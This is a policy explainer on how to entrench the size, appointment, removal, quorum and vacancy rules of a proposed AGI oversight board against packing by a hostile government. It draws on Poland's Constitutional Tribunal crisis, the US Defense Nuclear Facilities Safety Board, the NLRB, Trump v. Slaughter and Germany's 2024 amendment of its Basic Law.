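# How to protect the size and selection rules of an AGI oversight board from being changed

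## What an AGI oversight board is and how its composition can be overridden

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people in every kind of cognitive work. An AGI oversight board is a multi-member body with legal power to approve, refuse or halt steps in a government or company project to build AGI. Its members will sometimes have to refuse something that a president, a minister or a chief executive badly wants. Often that person also has some influence over the board's composition rules, which cover how many members it has, who appoints them, by what vote, for how long, and what happens to empty seats. A government that has lost a vote on the board may then be able to change these rules and hold the vote again.

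### What the board would decide

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes such a board for a scenario in which the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether this is likely or wise. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed the idea of such a project in 2024, when it urged a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project.

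Her board consists of civilians with enough technical competence to judge whether a model is safe, and it gets its authority from an act of Congress. Its two main powers are to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new compute threshold (roughly, with much more computing power than earlier runs) and the use of a trained model inside the project for particular kinds of research. The second power matters because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. Thieves may steal its weights, the project's staff may misuse it, or it may speed up AI research until people can no longer follow what is happening.

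The board would review the same model several times. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests checkpoints before the main training run begins, after it ends but before fine-tuning, before internal use, and whenever the project wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. If the team cannot make the case, the project stops there.

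Routine and reversible matters, such as a new evaluation technique or a change in reporting requirements, would need only a simple majority of the board. Deploying a new model internally, or restarting training after a pause, would need a supermajority, meaning a set share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the share.

This design makes it much easier to stop training than to start it. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, and the president could order a halt alone. If the concern isn't resolved at a lower level, the board has the final say on whether training resumes. Anyone who wants to slow the project therefore has little need to capture the board, so the motive to capture it lies with people who want its approval.

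If Hastings-Woodhouse is right, they will probably have that motive quite often. She argues that the project should hold strictly to the safety-case standard, but that it may be able to train very advanced models before it can make watertight safety cases for them. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A board that does its job would then be refusing permission, perhaps repeatedly, to a government that believes it is in a race.

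The board's remit is limited to technical safety. It may order a halt, but it does not decide how to negotiate with a rival state during one or how to use the finished system strategically. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the remit partly to avoid concentrating too much power in the board. She concedes that the line between safety and strategy is blurry, since fear of falling behind can affect how much risk the members will tolerate.

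The board in this design has a binding vote, whereas the wartime precedent she discusses, the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee of 1945, only advised the president. The four physicists who advised the committee were not full members of it. A government has much less reason to take over an advisory body, because it can ignore the advice.

The design is less detailed on composition. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests borrowing the appointment method of two US nuclear safety bodies, under which the president nominates members and the Senate confirms them, but she doesn't set a number of seats or protect the rules from later change. She gives more attention to who should count as an expert. Published machine learning researchers tend to put the risk lower than people who work directly on safety. In one survey of 111 AI experts that she cites, most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of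 catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how much risk a respondent saw. She therefore wants candidates with specific expertise in loss of control and egregious misuse, and suggests looking for them in research organisations independent of the AGI laboratories. This criterion is sensible, but a government that changed it from "expertise in catastrophic risk" to "expertise in machine learning" would probably get a more permissive board without changing the number of seats.

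### Packing

Packing means changing the composition rules to change who holds the majority. For example, suppose a nine-seat board that decides by simple majority refuses a training run by 6 votes to 3. The six opponents have fixed terms, and the government cannot lawfully dismiss them. Instead, it asks the legislature to expand the board to thirteen seats, fills the four new seats with people who favour the run, and resubmits the request. The request passes by 7 votes to 6. The six opponents have lost their majority even though the rule against dismissal kept them on the board.

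A supermajority rule for the board's decisions increases the number of seats a government must add to gain control, but doesn't prevent it from adding them. If approval requires two thirds of the votes, the government in the example needs nine new seats instead of four, giving it 12 of 18 votes. But a bill that adds nine seats needs as many votes in the legislature as a bill that adds four. The larger increase is harder to present as a routine administrative change, which offers some protection. However, the bill could lower the threshold instead of adding seats.

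A government can also pack a board by shrinking it. Suppose six of the nine members oppose the government. If four of them reach the end of their terms and the legislature abolishes their seats as they fall empty, the government wins by 3 to 2. Giving the power of appointment to someone friendlier to the government, or shortening terms so that opponents leave sooner, can have the same effect more slowly. A clause that fixes only the number of seats would not prevent either change.

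### Entrenchment

These manoeuvres work because, in most legislatures and organisations, whoever made a rule can usually change it by the same vote. If Congress creates the board by statute, a later Congress can alter it by statute. That takes a majority in each chamber and the president's signature. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to pass it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report.

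The veto is an obstacle to packing the board only when the president opposes packing. In Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario, the project sits under the executive branch, so the president may well have the strongest interest in a friendlier board. The president would also decide whether to sign the bill and would nominate the new members.

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law or decision. Drafters have five main ways of doing it:

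- They can write the composition rules into a constitution, so that changing them takes a constitutional amendment.
- They can require a supermajority, or the consent of several chambers, for any change.
- They can put the rules in a treaty, so that one state cannot lawfully alter them without the others.
- They can give a guarantor, meaning an authority outside the government or company concerned, the power to fill seats or to enforce the rules.
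- They can make any change depend on the consent of the board itself.

In each case, anyone trying to pack the board must win over an additional person or body. How well this protects the board depends largely on how independent that person or body is, and on whether an ordinary vote can change the clause that requires their agreement. A statute that fixes the board at nine seats "unless two thirds of both chambers agree" offers little protection if a simple majority can repeal that clause.

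### What exists in late 2026

As far as public reporting shows, by mid-November 2026 no government had set up an AGI project under a board with binding powers. The United States had a task force, a voluntary agreement and some bills. None of these amounts to an oversight board, but they show who currently holds the power to appoint.

President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority or budget and answers to the president and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Its first task is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. According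 to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, the Force will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Officials told the Journal that the government would still rely primarily on industry to manage risk.

The Force can therefore recommend, but it cannot refuse a training run. Its members keep the powers of their separate offices. Andrew Ferguson, one of the four leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which Stan reports is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The president named the leaders in a social media post and could presumably replace them, or add enough others to outnumber them, in the same way. The charter allows the work to continue past 120 days or an agency to take it over, so the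 Force might become more permanent. However, its stated purpose is competitive. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports Clayton as saying that Trump had insisted on American primacy in the field and that "the risk of not being first is high". A real board would face the same pressure when it had to refuse something.

A month later, on 5 November, the Justice Department announced a second task force, made up of department officials. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it coordinates the department's enforcement work on AI and serves as the department's main contact with the Force. It does not issue licenses.

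Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of each company's board of directors. The committee oversees the process, receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find, but these powers do not include a veto over training.

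Each company designates its own committee from directors chosen by its owners or trustees. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also provides for no common auditor appointed by the government. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the document "almost like a constitution" and that nobody can legally enforce it. In terms of entrenchment, it is close to the opposite of a constitution, since a signatory can drop the commitment or reshuffle its committee without anyone else's consent. The text does allow that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law. Trump said at the same time that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

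The proposal with the most powerful backers is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 3 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to forbid the development of superintelligent systems and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency that could monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as a permit system in which the secretary of a Department of Artificial Intelligence would also decide what counts as "advanced".

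The bill gives the power to approve or refuse permits to a department under one secretary. It also includes a board of experts, but the board only advises. A hostile government would gain very little by packing the board, because the secretary could overrule its advice anyway. The weak point is the secretary's own post, because the president appoints the secretary with the Senate's consent and can normally dismiss them at will. Anyone who wanted to use this bill to set up an oversight board would have to move the permit power from the secretary to the board. The board's composition rules would be worth protecting from change only after that move.

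An earlier bill, *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2025, would require the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Its members would be senior Pentagon officials who sit by virtue of their office, with the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. Here too, whoever appoints those officials could choose the committee's members without adding seats.

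Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. AsiaOne reports that they plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on liability for harm. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI developers. Pending bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Sanders told NPR that he plans several AI bills next year and still wants the ban (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

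Trump can veto any bill creating a board, and the Democrats cannot override him alone. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* gave an early count of at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats for the Democrats, with 2 Senate and 25 House races still open. Even if they won all of those races, they would have 56 senators and 277 representatives, short of the 67 and 290 needed for a two-thirds vote of the full membership. A law creating a board would therefore need Republican votes, the president's signature, or a place in one of the routine bills that Congress must pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", particularly if a crisis builds support for it.

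A board created by any of these routes would depend on an ordinary statute, which a later Congress could change unless the drafters added a protection that Congress could not simply repeal. Control of both chambers just changed parties in a single election, and the next election is two years away.

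## Deciding which rules to lock

Locking a rule makes it hard to repair as well as hard to abuse, so a drafter has reason to lock as few as possible. Which rules to lock depends on what a hostile majority could do if it could change each one by an ordinary vote. A hostile majority is a group of legislators, usually allied with the executive, who want the board to approve something it has refused. They can get their way by rewriting some rules, but they can also take control by doing nothing, for example by never filling an empty seat, and a ban on rewriting the rules does not prevent this.

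### Number of seats

How well a lock stops a majority from adding or abolishing seats depends on whether the statute states a fixed number, a range or a formula.

A fixed board size, such as nine members, is the easiest to defend because any change needs a visible amendment. An overworked board cannot add members without such an amendment, but this drawback is probably small because the board can hire staff or split into panels instead.

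Locking a range of board sizes instead of an exact number loses most of the protection the lock should provide. Suppose the statute allows seven to thirteen seats and the board has nine members, six of whom oppose the government. The government can appoint four supporters and win votes 7 to 6 without asking the legislature to change the statute.

A board with a maximum size but no minimum is easier to shrink. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has a statutory maximum of 15 members and no minimum. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a 2025 executive order required the commission to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum. The committee had nine members over the past year. In November 2026 the commission published a rule setting a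 minimum of seven, which takes effect in February 2027 unless the commission receives significant objections first. The rule offers some protection, but the commission wrote it and could presumably lower the minimum in the same way.

A formula ties the number of seats to something else, such as one seat for each state in a joint project or one for each company that trains models above a compute threshold. This suits a board whose membership ought to grow, but whoever controls the input also controls the board's size. If a regulator can lower the compute threshold, it can add seats without changing the formula. A fixed number is safer for a national board.

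### Appointing authorities and the vote to appoint

The appointing authority is the person or body entitled to fill a given seat. Dividing the seats among several authorities prevents any one of them from choosing the majority, but the division needs the same protection as the number of seats. Otherwise, the legislature can keep the board at nine seats and let the president fill three more of them.

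The share of votes needed to appoint members matters most when a legislature elects or confirms them. Under a two-thirds rule, a party with 56 of 100 senators needs 11 votes from outside the party to confirm anyone. If it can lower the threshold to a simple majority, it needs none. Lowering the threshold affects the board only as seats fall empty, so it is slower than adding seats. A high threshold also makes it easier for a minority to keep seats empty.

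Drafters also have to decide when an appointment becomes valid. Poland's constitution left this open, and that gap determined who controlled its Constitutional Tribunal. Article 194 of the 1997 constitution sets the Tribunal at fifteen judges and has the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elect each one to a single nine-year term. Nobody amended that article during the dispute that began in 2015.

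On 8 October 2015, less than three weeks before an election, the outgoing Sejm elected five judges. Three were to replace judges whose terms ended on 6 November, before the new Sejm first met. The other two were for seats that would become vacant only in December. The old majority had given itself the power to fill those seats in a statute it passed that June. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm, in which the Law and Justice party held a majority, declared all five elections void and, on 2 December, elected five people of its own. Duda swore in four of them that night.

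The next day, the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had been entitled to fill the three November seats but not the two December ones, and that the president had to swear in the three judges elected to the November seats. He did not swear them in. Later that month, the new majority passed a statute raising the number of judges needed for a ruling by the full bench from nine to thirteen. The Tribunal recognised only twelve sitting judges, so it could reach thirteen only by admitting people whose election it considered invalid. The twelve struck down the statute in March 2016, and the government refused to publish their ruling.

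The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, kept the three disputed judges from hearing cases until his own term ended in December 2016. His successor, whom the new Sejm had elected to the Tribunal a year earlier, let them hear cases. In *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel that included one of them was not a "tribunal established by law", but the ruling didn't remove them from the Tribunal.

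Both sides had tried to fill seats that were not theirs to fill, and a rule against filling a seat long before it falls empty would have stopped the first attempt. The more damaging gap was that the constitution had no provision for a president who refused to administer the oath, a requirement found only in statute. The Tribunal could rule on who had won the seats but could not seat the winners. An oversight board needs a rule that a validly chosen member takes office on a set date, with or without a ceremony, and a named court to decide disputes about who was validly chosen.

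### Eligibility, terms and renewal

A majority can also change who may sit by removing a limit on party membership, as well as by redefining the required expertise. Even when such a limit stays in place, it is weaker than it looks, because it caps one side's seats without guaranteeing any to the other. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which decides disputes between US employers and workers, has five seats. Mondaq's *Senate Confirms Macy + Prouty To Labor Board* (2026) reports that the August 2026 confirmations gave it three Republicans and one Democrat, with a Democratic seat left empty. One Republican siding with the Democrats would change the result at 3 to 2, but only produces a tie at 3 to 1.

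Shortening terms removes opponents fastest if the new length applies to sitting members, so a clause that exempts them from any change provides much of the protection of a full lock. The rule for when a term starts matters too. On the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a new five-year term begins when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so a slow appointment shortens the new member's time in office. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a member who took her oath nearly two years into her term and could not serve a second one. If terms began with the oath instead, a government could delay several appointments so that the terms ended together, which would let one later government fill a large share of the seats.

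If the government can reappoint members, a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to avoid refusing the government in the last year of the first. A single, fairly long term removes that reason, but it returns if a later law can make members eligible for reappointment.

### Quorum, empty seats and holdover

A quorum is the smallest number of members who must be in office or present for the board to act. A holdover rule lets a member stay after their term ends until a successor takes office. These rules, along with those for filling empty seats, determine whether a government can change the board's majority by failing to appoint members. This isn't strictly packing, because the rules stay the same.

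Suppose again that six of nine members oppose the government. Their terms end, the government nominates no successors, and no holdover rule keeps them in office. With a quorum of three, the government's three supporters can approve the training run by themselves, but with a quorum of seven, they cannot act until four more members join them. A hostile majority will therefore want to lower the quorum when it has a few loyal members on the board, and to raise it, as Poland's did, when the board is against the majority.

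The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) shows that neglect can harm a board even when nobody changes its rules. Congress created it in 1988 to provide independent safety oversight of the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. There are now ten of these sites, with about 100 facilities, and the board has around 110 staff. It can make recommendations but can't forbid anything, so it is weaker than an AGI oversight board would be, though the energy secretary must answer its formal recommendations in writing.

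The statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, reproduced in DNFSB (2023), provides for five civilian members who are respected experts in nuclear safety. No more than three may belong to the same party. The president nominates members and the Senate confirms them, including when a seat falls vacant. GAO's account of this process includes no deadlines, and the board last had all five members in 2017.

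The board's trouble keeping a quorum began before the present administration. In December 2022, when three members were left, ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2022) warned that the board could lose its quorum within ten months unless President Joe Biden got someone confirmed. According to DNFSB's *Press Releases*, Biden announced his choice of Patricia Lee in February 2023 and the Senate confirmed her 17 months later, in July 2024. In October 2023, while her nomination was pending, the board fell below its quorum of three for the first time in its history.

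Lee's arrival restored the quorum for about half a year. The board lost it again on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired (DNFSB, 2025). That left two members, Lee and the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, whose term was due to end that October.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 then made things worse by barring members from serving past the end of their terms except to preserve a quorum. DNFSB officials told GAO that the aim was to ensure turnover among members who did not work well together, after a 2018 review had blamed the agency's problems on a divided board. The exception protects only an existing quorum, so it does not help once the board has too few members. Summers had no quorum to preserve and left on 18 October 2025. DNFSB's *Acting Chairman Thomas A. Summers Concludes Tenure* (2025) states that he first delegated some powers to senior staff,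 including the power to require reports from the department.

An ordinary holdover rule would have let Summers stay, but two members would still have been one short of a quorum. The 2020 limit explains the fall from two members to one. The quorum was lost because, under presidents of both parties, nobody had a duty to fill seats on time.

Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. GAO reports that after a year without a quorum, the agency can offer essentially only non-binding advice. That year ended on 31 January 2026. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the board had sent the White House a list of possible nominees. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group, wrote in 2026 that neither the president nor Senate Republicans had pushed to nominate or confirm a new member.

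The board has also lost access to information. In a July report to Congress that she signed alone, Lee (2026) called the obstacles facing the board "the most significant in its history". The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, some for meetings and reports that the board's staff had long had access to. The staff could not review electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosive devices from stray current at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas.

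Tri-Valley CAREs attributes this to the missing members. Board officials had told GAO in 2025 that the department might take an incomplete board less seriously, but department officials said the board's membership did not affect their daily dealings with it. The timing fits the board officials' worry but doesn't prove it. Lee's report also mentions serious earlier access problems that led Congress to intervene in 2021, and the board had a quorum that year.

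ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* described Lee as the board's only member in July 2026. As far as public reporting shows, that was also true in late November, when Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported that the board still lacked access to the nuclear site in Nevada. Lee's term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). If nobody joins her before then, the 2020 limit will require her to leave, and the board will still have five seats and a party limit but no members.

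*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that control of frontier AI requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to exercise it. The DNFSB still has an expert staff, but it has lost much of its authority and some of its information.

If the law forbade any training run that the AGI oversight board had not approved, a government that needed the board's approval would block itself by leaving seats empty. By contrast, the energy department can carry on while the DNFSB lacks a quorum because it needs no permission. The statute should therefore state that no training run can be approved without a quorum. It should also base the quorum on the number of members in office, or a few members could block every decision by staying away.

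Approval should require a fixed number of seats, such as six of nine, because a threshold based on a share of those voting takes fewer votes to meet when fewer members take part. The DNFSB's procedure for written votes requires three participants and a majority of them, so two people can decide for a board of five. The NLRB has a better custom. National Law Review's *Trump's Latest NLRB Pick Could Swing Biden-Era Precedent* (2026) explains that the NLRB's two Republican members held back from overturning earlier decisions until they had a third Republican vote, even though they outnumbered the one Democrat. But only custom restrained them, and a less patient majority could have ignored it.

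Delegation is another way around a quorum. After the US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) regained its quorum in January 2026, it ruled that its regional directors could keep using delegated powers if it lost the quorum again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). This is useful for routine labour cases, but on an AGI oversight board it would let a government empty the seats and get approval from an official instead. The rules should therefore bar the board from delegating its power to approve.

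A general holdover rule prevents a government from removing opponents simply by letting their terms run out. But members whose terms have ended stay only until the government names a successor, which may make them cautious. A government that likes the current members can also keep them by nominating nobody, which particularly benefits the first cohort. Limiting holdovers to perhaps a year reduces both problems, provided that a fallback appointment rule then gives someone else the power to fill the seat.

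### Removal

Locking the number of seats achieves little if the government can dismiss members at will. The government can keep nine seats, dismiss the six members who voted against its wishes and appoint six others. The usual protection is a clause that allows dismissal only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. In the United States, this protection is now mostly unavailable for boards with executive power.

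On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such restrictions. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The majority did not fully define executive power, but said it included issuing binding regulations, deciding cases within the agency, suing in federal court and, more generally, carrying out a mandate from Congress "against private parties".

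A board that could forbid a company from training a model would almost certainly fall within that description. A board that could only refuse the government's own project would probably fall within it too, even if it argued that it regulates no private party, because it would still exercise power within the executive branch.

The Court left some exceptions. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board could hardly claim. It also left open the position of some specialised courts and lower-ranking officials. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes the majority as allowing Congress to set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Such a body could probably investigate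 and report, but it is much more doubtful that it could veto a training run.

Even before the Supreme Court's ruling, for-cause protection worked slowly. According to BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and the FTC's other Democrat in March 2025. Lower courts sided with her, but the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case, and it ruled 15 months after she was fired. A government that wanted approval for one training run could get it in less time than that. Where for-cause protection is still lawful, such as in another country or a company's charter, it should keep the member in office until a court has ruled.

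For a US federal board, the best remaining defences are the quorum and the number of votes needed for approval. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum requirements, supermajority voting and Senate confirmation among the tools that Congress still has, but warns that they may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. Suppose approval takes six votes on the nine-seat board and the president dismisses all six opponents. The three supporters still cannot approve anything until the Senate confirms three more people. This helps only while the Senate is willing to reject the president's nominees. If the president's party controls the Senate and confirms by simple majority, the president could replace the opponents quickly.

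### What to lock first

The rules that can change control of the board fastest rank highest. Two rules that are easy substitutes for each other share a place, because if only one were locked, a hostile majority would change the other instead.

1. **Number of seats and appointing authorities.** One bill can change the majority through either of them. Lock a fixed number and the exact division of seats among the authorities.
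2. **Removal.** Dismissal at will defeats the first lock. Allow dismissal only for cause where the constitution permits it. A US federal board probably has to rely on the next item instead.
3. **Quorum and votes needed for approval.** Lock both as numbers of seats, with the rules that no quorum means no approval and that nobody can delegate the power to approve.
4. **Filling of empty seats.** This covers the earliest and latest date for an appointment, the moment it takes effect, the court that settles disputes and the holdover rule. These clauses look like administrative detail, but their absence did the damage in both Poland and the DNFSB.
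5. **Vote needed to appoint.** A change works only as seats fall empty, so it is slower. It still deserves a lock wherever a legislature appoints. Germany left this vote in ordinary law when it wrote most of its constitutional court's other composition rules into its constitution in 2024.
6. **Length of terms and renewal.** Lock the ban on renewal and the principle that no change applies to sitting members. The length itself can then stay in ordinary law, at some risk, since a new length would affect only later appointments.
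7. **Eligibility.** Lock the basic conditions, such as independence from the AI companies and the project, and any limit on party membership.

The detailed definition of expertise is better left in ordinary law. The skills needed to judge a safety case will change quickly, and a list written in 2026 could exclude the best candidates a few years later. A hostile majority could rewrite the definition to suit itself, but this would only change who is eligible for future seats. Application procedures, staffing and meeting schedules can also stay in ordinary law, as can members' pay, as long as nobody can cut it during a member's term.

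## Writing the board's composition into a constitution

Writing the composition rules into a constitution gives them the strongest protection that a country's own law can offer. A statute that conflicts with the constitution is void, so if the constitution gives a board nine seats, a statute adding four more has no effect. A majority that wants the extra seats must first amend the constitution, which usually requires more votes, approval from more bodies, or more time than passing a statute.

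Writing the board's composition into a constitution protects it only if a court is willing to strike down a statute that changes it and the government obeys the ruling. Poland's government refused to obey such a ruling in 2016. Judges sometimes extend constitutional protection themselves, as Canada's Supreme Court did for its own composition in 2014, but a drafter can't count on that.

### Germany's amendment of December 2024

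Until 2024, Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, contained little about who sits on the Federal Constitutional Court. It required the Bundestag (the elected parliament) and the Bundesrat (the chamber of the 16 state governments) to each elect half the judges. An ordinary statute set the number of judges and the length of their terms.

In 2019 the writer Maximilian Steinbeis imagined how a government could sideline Germany's Federal Constitutional Court without changing its two panels or replacing their judges. In his scenario, which Hamenstädt retells in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, a new chancellor passes a statute creating a third panel and gives it every case in which someone challenges the government. A legislature could do the same to an oversight board by leaving its nine seats alone and moving the power to approve training runs to a new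 body.

The Bundestag passed the amendment on 19 December 2024 by 600 votes to 69, more than the 489 needed for two thirds of its 733 members. The Bundesrat agreed the next day. Its resolution, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024), confirms the required two-thirds majority but gives no count. According to DW's *Germany moves to protect top court against far right* (2024), the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens, the conservative CDU/CSU, the liberal FDP and the Left voted in favour. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) opposed it and accused the other parties of refusing to let it help choose judges.

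The sponsors had good reason to hurry, because the chancellor had lost a confidence vote three days earlier and an election was due in February 2025. Hamenstädt points out that no group hostile to the Court yet held the third of the votes needed to block an amendment. In the Bundestag elected that February, the parties behind the amendment have 414 of 630 seats, six short of two thirds, so they would now need votes from the Left or the AfD to pass it.

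The new text follows the old statute closely, but moves only part of it into the constitution:

| Rule | Where it is now |
|---|---|
| Two panels of eight judges | Basic Law |
| Each chamber elects half of each panel | Basic Law |
| One twelve-year term, no re-election, age limit of 68 | Basic Law |
| Judges stay until a successor takes office | Basic Law |
| Permission for the other chamber to fill a seat after a deadline | Basic Law |
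| The deadline and procedure for doing so | Ordinary law |
| Two-thirds vote to elect a judge | Ordinary law |
| Number of judges who must take part in a ruling | Ordinary law |
| Division of cases between the panels | Ordinary law |

The sponsors chose rules that had worked for decades and that they did not expect to change. In the official reasons for the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024), they point out that a commission reviewed the Court's structure in the 1990s and found the two panels and their size appropriate. The drafters of a new AGI oversight board would have no such record. If nine members proved too few, adding a tenth would require a constitutional amendment.

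The list also omits the number of judges needed for a ruling, so a simple majority in the Bundestag could still raise it, as the Polish majority did. Ulrich Karpenstein, vice president of the German Bar Association, welcomed the amendment but told DW that a simple majority should no longer be able to change the voting rules for either elections or decisions. The amendment rules out Steinbeis's third panel, but a majority could still try to move sensitive cases to whichever existing panel it preferred. If an oversight board works in panels, its constitutional text should reserve approvals for the full board.

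### Why the two-thirds vote stayed in ordinary law

The most disputed omission was the two-thirds vote each chamber needs to elect a judge. In practice, this requirement forces the parties to agree on candidates. A simple majority in the Bundestag can still change it, because it is only in the Court's statute.

The sponsors worried that a blocking minority, a group with just over a third of the votes, could reject every candidate. As long as the threshold for appointments is in the statute, the other parties can lower it by an ordinary vote and fill the seats. If it were in the Basic Law, they would need two thirds of both chambers to lower it, and the same group could block that change as well as the appointments.

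Andrea Lindholz of the CDU/CSU defended the omission on these grounds in the final debate (Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht, 207. Sitzung*, 2024). She and her colleagues thought that a destructive minority of one third was the more likely danger and that a threshold in the constitution would make it worse.

Böckenförde (2024), in *Resilience lite*, had criticised the plan when the parties announced it that July. He objected mainly that a simple majority could still rewrite the election procedure. He also objected that the procedure for breaking a deadlock would be only in the statute, and that the Bundestag could amend the statute without the Bundesrat's consent. The state justice ministers had proposed protection on all three points. Böckenförde thought the federal parties had refused the consent requirement because they did not want the states to gain power, even if that left the Court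 less protected.

On the two-thirds vote, he cited Michael Eichberger, a former judge of the Court. Eichberger accepted that a minority could block appointments, but thought this argument was conclusive only if the constitution offered no way around the minority. The parties were creating such a way at the same time, which made their argument much weaker.

The final text addresses part of the criticism. Article 93 of the Basic Law now permits an ordinary law under which the other chamber elects a judge if the responsible chamber misses a deadline. It doesn't require such a law, so a simple majority could repeal the procedure. But it does make the procedure constitutional, which could otherwise have been in doubt because each chamber is entitled to elect half the judges.

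The procedure itself is in the companion statute, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes* (2024). It works as follows:

1. When a judge's term ends, the responsible chamber has two months to elect a successor.
2. If it fails, it must ask the Court to propose candidates. The Court can also propose them unprompted, so the chamber cannot stall by never asking. The proposal doesn't bind the chamber.
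3. Three months after the Court's proposal, the other chamber may elect the judge too. Both chambers then have the right, and whichever succeeds first fills the seat.
4. The new judge counts as the choice of the chamber that was originally responsible, so that chamber also gets to elect the next successor.

The sponsors allowed about a month for the Court's proposal, so the responsible chamber has roughly six months in all. The states had suggested waiting a year before the other chamber took over.

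The other chamber also needs a two-thirds majority, so this fallback appointment rule fails if minorities can block the vote in both chambers. Böckenförde thought it highly improbable that the AfD would join enough state governments to block a vote in the Bundesrat. But a state must cast all its votes the same way and has to abstain if its coalition partners disagree, which makes a two-thirds majority harder to reach even without a hostile party in government.

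On the third objection, Lindholz replied that requiring the Bundesrat's consent to changes in the statute would not guarantee protection if problems arose with elections. This is true but doesn't address the worry about a hostile majority in the Bundestag. When the Bundesrat debated the amendment, Bremen's mayor, Andreas Bovenschulte, argued that if the two-thirds vote stayed in ordinary law, requiring the Bundesrat's consent was the obvious way to protect it. The Bundesrat's *Stenografischer Bericht, 1050. Sitzung* (2024) records that Bremen supported the amendment anyway and wanted to keep pressing for the consent requirement. At present the Bundesrat can object to a change, but the Bundestag can override the objection, and needs a two-thirds vote to do so only if two thirds of the Bundesrat objected.

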